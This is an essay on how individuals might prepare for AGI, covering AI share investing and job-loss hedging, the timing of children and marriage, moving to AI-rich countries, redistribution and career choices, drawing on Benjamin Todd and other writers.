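In late 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, especially those of technology companies focused on AI, and that growing use of debt to pay for AI infrastructure could make a fall in prices more damaging. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle all raised billions of dollars by selling bonds that year. The companies now depend more on lenders than they did when Todd wrote about a crash, so a disappointing year could do more damage, though investors can't tell from this whether or when a crash will come.

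For investors who want more exposure than shares give them, *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* suggests long-dated options, which let someone bet on a large amount of stock with a small amount of money. If the bet fails, they lose only what they paid for the options. But options expire, so an investor who is right about AGI but expects it a year too early can lose the whole stake, whereas a shareholder can keep waiting.

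### Who will earn the profits

AI could transform the economy without making today's AI companies very profitable. Someone who foresaw in the 1960s how important operating systems would become couldn't have bought shares in Microsoft or Apple, because both were founded in the 1970s. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition will push the price down, and most of the benefit will go to their customers. Chip makers may be safer for now, but an AGI that can do any engineer's job could presumably help a rival design better chips.

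Competitors can catch up with leading AI companies quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which helped cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day. Todd thought the model's efficiency was "pretty on trend" and was mainly surprised that a Chinese company was so close to the frontier. He wrote the following month that copying an existing model gets about ten times cheaper every year. If so, a company can charge high prices only while its model is clearly ahead, and it has to keep spending heavily to stay ahead. That spending benefits its chip suppliers as long as investors keep funding it.

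Technology shares in general are a poor substitute for AI shares. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on the "SaaSpocalypse", a nickname for the damage AI was doing to companies that sell software by subscription. These companies had spent fifteen years disrupting other industries, and many investors would have expected them to benefit from better computers.

An investor who can't tell which companies will do best could buy a fund that holds shares in companies around the world. Such a fund gains from companies that use AI as well as those that make it. It adds new companies only after they list on a stock exchange, so it misses their earlier gains.

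There's also an ethical objection to owning AI shares, especially for people who think AI is dangerous. In the comments on Todd's crash article, Greg Colbourn compared AI safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who own oil companies. Colbourn mainly worried that someone who expects to get rich from AI in the 2030s has a reason to oppose a pause in AI development. Todd shared this concern and said he felt uneasy. But he thought selling would cost far more than selling oil shares would, and that the extra money from keeping AI shares could do a lot of good if AI goes well.

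### AI shares as insurance for your job

A worker can have a good reason to own AI shares even if the market has priced them correctly. The shares may rise in a future where AI takes the worker's job, which is when the worker would most need the money.

Suppose someone with $100,000 to invest either buys only non-AI shares or puts half the money into AI. To keep things simple, the non-AI shares don't change in value.

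| What happens | Wages | No AI shares | Half in AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes the job and AI shares rise fivefold | Lost | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| AI takes the job but AI shares halve | Lost | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| AI disappoints and AI shares halve | Kept | $100,000 | $75,000 |

If only the first and third rows were possible, a dollar moved into AI shares would break even on average once the first row had a one in nine chance. But money is worth more to someone who has lost their job. If they'd have to cut their spending in half, each dollar would be worth four times as much to them (with γ = 2), and moving the first dollar would be worthwhile once that chance reached about 3%. This is insurance, which people buy even though it loses money on average.

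The second row shows the main weakness of the hedge. AI could take the worker's job while the profits go to customers, new companies or the government through taxes. Higher interest rates could also lower share prices just as wages fall. And if millions of workers want the same insurance, they will bid up the price of AI shares and earn less from them afterwards.

The insurance also works much better for a translator or an accountant than for someone who works in AI. An engineer at an AI company may already have a high salary and a lot of company stock, both of which depend on the boom. If it ends, they could lose their job and half their savings. Todd pointed out that AI safety organizations face a similar problem, because many of their donors have money in AI companies, and a crash would probably hit their other investments at the same time. A researcher at one of these organizations who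 puts their savings into Nvidia could lose their funding and much of their savings in the same month.

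## What to do now and what to put off

Todd applies the same forecast to people's time. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he suggested putting off anything AI will do much better in five years, and using the time for whatever would put you in a better position when AGI arrives. Docker found it hard to see what this meant in practice, so Todd gave examples.

Todd could write about AI or about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He chose AI because writing about it would be very valuable if an intelligence explosion was close, and he could write about effective altruism later if it wasn't. He and Docker also agreed that some projects, such as a book that takes years to write, might not be worth starting.

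The rule compares what waiting gains with what it costs. Suppose p is the chance that AGI arrives before the delay ends. G is what a person gains in that case by having kept the time free, and C is what the delay costs them if AGI doesn't arrive. Waiting makes sense if:

pG > (1 − p)C

Putting off essays about effective altruism loses almost nothing, because they'd be almost as useful five years later. Todd's choice to delay them therefore makes sense even if AGI is unlikely. When a delay would lose a lot, the probability of AGI matters a lot. If that probability is one in four, the gain from delaying if AGI arrives has to be more than three times the loss if it doesn't.

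The formula works less well for things people enjoy every year, since people who delay them lose those years of enjoyment whether or not AGI arrives. Levin (2026), in *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, recommends spending more time with elderly relatives, who may not live long enough to benefit from better medicine, and putting off a hike in the Andes. Todd also allowed for a bucket list, in case things go badly and these are the last five years.

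### Waiting to have children

Todd's other example, which he called "a little bit controversial", is waiting to start a family. He finds the idea tempting for people who would be about equally happy to start one now or in five years. They could use the time to earn money or work on AI safety, and they'd have a better idea of whether the future looked good before having a child. He added that many people aren't in this position, because they would lose a lot by waiting.

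That condition excludes more people than it may seem to. Suppose waiting five years would lower a couple's chance of ever having a child by 15 percentage points, unless AGI arrives and medicine makes up the difference. If p is one in four, they should wait only if five free years before AGI are worth more to them than 45% of the value of having a child, and few people who want children would value those years that highly.

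Levin's advice is broader, "Don't rush into having kids." He expects fertility medicine to improve so much in the 2030s that having a child in your 40s will be about as routine as it is for women in their 30s today. Women would then feel less pressure to settle for the wrong partner. But if AGI comes late, the medicine may come late too. A woman who waits from 35 to 40 would then have only the usual chance of having a child at 40, while waiting from 25 to 30 would lower her chances much less. Todd argues for saving because some mistakes are much harder to recover from than others, and the same reasoning counts against waiting to have children.

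Some people who like most of Levin's list disagree most with this item. They think having children is probably good despite the risk from AI, partly because they value the new lives and partly because they want more people to have children. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) also told readers to have children, except perhaps a handful of people uniquely placed to help with AI risk. Mowshowitz would rather exist briefly than never exist. This preference is a reply to Todd's idea of waiting to see whether the future looks good, but not to Levin, who isn't telling anyone to have fewer children.

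Short timelines can also be a reason to hurry. In *Should you marry her?*, Ajeya Cotra estimated that a marriage starting today will last about ten years on average before AI changes life beyond recognition. Waiting two years would use up 4% of a fifty-year marriage but 20% of a ten-year one. In *Til death or the Singularity*, Cotra, who is 31, estimated a one in six chance of dying because of AI before 40 and compared marrying now to marrying before going off to war. The same reasoning applies to people who want children mainly for the years they would spend together.

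### Moving to a country with AI wealth

If AI makes a few countries much richer than the rest, it may matter a lot which country you belong to. Docker said that countries that do well out of AI will be able to redistribute more. One of Levin's readers said that a country with no big AI companies to tax could probably afford only a much smaller basic income.

Docker doubted that anyone could become a US citizen in time, having heard of people who were still waiting after 15 years. Todd guessed that someone who arrived on a work visa could apply after five to seven years, or around 2030. He said he wasn't doing this himself because moving to the US would be too big a sacrifice and he was "too lazy", though he might regret it.

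His guess leaves out the wait for a green card, which can be the longest part. Most people must hold a green card (permanent residence) for five years before applying for citizenship, or three if they're married to a citizen, according to the US government's guide, *Become a U.S. citizen through naturalization*. Years on a work visa don't count. In USAFacts' *How long can it take to become a US citizen?* (2025), many routes through an employer take less than 13 years in total, but some Indian applicants need more than 20. The law limits each country's citizens to 7% of the capped visas, so Indian professionals who applied for one common type in 2013 were only becoming eligible for green cards in 2025. Todd's seven years is realistic for someone who gets a green card within two years of arriving.

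The route became less certain in 2026. In May, the immigration agency told its officers in a memo to treat green card applications from inside the country as "extraordinary discretionary relief", and a spokesperson said most people who were in the US temporarily would have to apply from their home countries. After protests, the government said the memo only restated existing law, according to Samson's *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* (2026). By October, more than 813,000 people were waiting for a decision on citizenship, according to India New England News' *US Citizenship Approvals Slow as Application Backlog Tops 813,000* (2026). In November, the government proposed stricter rules for employer-sponsored green cards, according to The New Indian Express' *US proposes stricter green card rules, longer hiring process for foreign workers* (2026).

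Someone who moves in January 2027 and gets a green card two years later could apply for citizenship in January 2034, more than two years after the end of Todd's window for the start of an intelligence explosion. Todd answers that the explosion would last several years, and that the US would hopefully not throw out people who had worked there for so long. They might not even need a passport, since many foreign residents also got the stimulus payments that the US government sent out in 2020. A machine-written summary of Todd's 2024 essay also lists close US allies among the countries to consider. If that is right, many people already have a suitable citizenship.

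### Will governments share the wealth?

All of this assumes that rich countries will redistribute wealth. Todd expects them to, partly out of inertia. He said that US taxes are about 30% of GDP and that much of the money goes to welfare programs, so a richer country would redistribute more under the same policies.

The US mostly taxes income from work. *Forging a new AGI social contract* puts income and payroll taxes at 84% of federal revenue and warns that this tax base could collapse if wages fall. The danger depends on how well the government taxes owners. In the earlier example where AI labor grows tenfold and nothing else does, wages fall by 60%, but everyone else's income grows more than ninefold. Even a much lower tax rate on that income would bring in more than the government lost from wages. But owners can put off tax on rising share prices until they sell, and some live abroad,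 so the government might need new taxes to collect that money.

Todd relied more on politics. He thought that if AI pushed down everyone's wages while a few people in technology became trillionaires, voters would demand a share, and only a firmly entrenched authoritarian government could ignore them. Docker suggested that voters could also fail to get a share if one company reached superintelligence first and became too powerful before the government could respond. Todd agreed that this would cause a lot of problems.

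*The Intelligence Curse* describes how redistribution could fail more gradually. Governments funded by oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing people's work, and AGI could put every government in that position. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

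Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their citizens, though. Kuwait shares its oil wealth generously with its citizens and almost never lets foreign workers become citizens. If AI-rich countries do the same, a passport will be worth most to people who got it before the boom, which supports Todd's advice. But in Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family has kept much of the oil money, and citizenship has done little for most people.

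### Staying ahead of automation

Todd recommends that, while wages last, people work either as close to AI as possible, by improving it or putting it to use, or as far from it as possible, by doing what it is worst at. Work close to AI already pays extremely well, and people will remain the bottleneck for longest in the work AI does worst.

Todd expects AI to improve fastest at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, because developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. He expects slower progress on long, vague projects, such as managing people or deciding what a company should build. Customers may also prefer a person for some services, such as a guide who takes them to dinner in a desert tent. Docker suggested that nursing and physiotherapy would also be harder to automate, because they involve moving around and dealing with unpredictable situations.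 Todd agreed that robots are behind but warned that this could change quickly.

In 2026 Todd advised students who could become consultants not to train as plumbers, because office jobs still pay much more. Suppose a consultant earns $100,000 and a plumber $60,000, and the consultant's pay falls by 5% a year while the plumber's rises by 3%. The plumber's salary overtakes the consultant's after a little over six years, but it takes about 14 years for the plumber to earn as much in total. Becoming a plumber looks much better if the consultant's job disappears suddenly, but Todd thinks students can reduce that risk by choosing office work that involves management or social skills. He sees a stronger case for a trade than in the past for someone already undecided between a trade and college.

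Advice about particular skills can go out of date quickly. In 2023, Mowshowitz suggested learning to code. By May 2026, Todd was singling out engineers who review AI-written code as more valuable than ever.

### Resilience and news

Someone once told Todd to imagine knowing that in two years the first weeks of COVID would begin and then never stop. His advice for coping is deliberately ordinary, and most of it is about routines that lower stress. He likes the idea of living in the countryside, where he'd feel calmer and a bit safer from a pandemic or a nuclear attack. He moved to the countryside early in the COVID pandemic and found the following year much more pleasant than it would have been in London. But most jobs close to AI and many of the informed people he recommends getting to know are in a few big cities, so living in the countryside could make some of his other advice harder to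 follow.

For news, Todd suggests choosing about five good sources and reading them once a week or at the end of each day, instead of scrolling constantly. Some people might take one day a week off their phones. He sometimes unplugs for a week on a meditation retreat. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he watched a forecast of the chance of a nuclear attack on London and could ignore most other news, because he would use that number to decide whether to leave. This works when a decision depends on one number and somebody forecasts it well. Otherwise, he recommends having someone to ask, such as a friend who can tell you how good a new AI model really is.

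Some people also prepare for disasters that AI could make more likely, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. One proposal is to spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on broadly useful preparations, then go back to helping prevent the disasters. These preparations would only help in scenarios between AI killing everyone and life going on as normal, which is a good reason to keep the budget small. Levin suggests copying irreplaceable photos and documents to a drive that isn't connected to the internet, which fits easily within that budget.

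Mowshowitz was skeptical of special preparations and recommended only things that people should do anyway, such as staying healthy and flexible. Mowshowitz argued that people who live as if there were no future enjoy it for a few weeks or months and then begin to dread what comes next. Even people who think AI will probably kill everyone soon should do a few bucket-list items early but otherwise live normally, which includes saving for retirement. Americans can usually empty a retirement account early by paying income tax and a 10% penalty, so they can still use the savings if AGI arrives before they retire.

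### Planning for 2029 and for 2050

The ordering rule has a problem, because nobody knows how long the delay will be. Todd addresses this in his 2026 book, *80,000 Hours*, and in interviews about it. He plans around all three of his scenarios, from AGI by about 2029 to a plateau of decades. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he called the plateau increasingly unlikely, but added that even the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, leave roughly a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2050. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that most people shouldn't commit to either short or long timelines.

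Todd thinks people should ask when they could do the most good, which may not be when AGI arrives. A senior government official has influence now and may be right to concentrate on the next few years. A new graduate has little influence yet and could matter more if AGI takes longer to arrive, so they have more reason to build skills first. He thinks everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead, because there will be useful things to do after AGI too.

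Todd argued that training is worthwhile even for someone with a five-year horizon, because a year that makes you 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years. That is slightly too optimistic. After a year of full-time training, four years at 120% produce 4.8 years of work, compared with five without training. They'd break even after six years, including the year of training. But Todd said many people can gain much more than 20%, and with a 50% gain they'd break even within three years. Training also looks better if the last years before AGI matter most, because it then takes up a less important year.

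The book and the interviews are about careers, and the published summary of Todd's conversation with Qureshi doesn't repeat or change his advice on saving and investing. Its most closely related recommendation is to donate to organizations working on AI risk. Someone who follows both pieces of advice has to divide their spare money between saving and donating, since $10,000 donated in 2026 won't be available if they lose their job in 2030.
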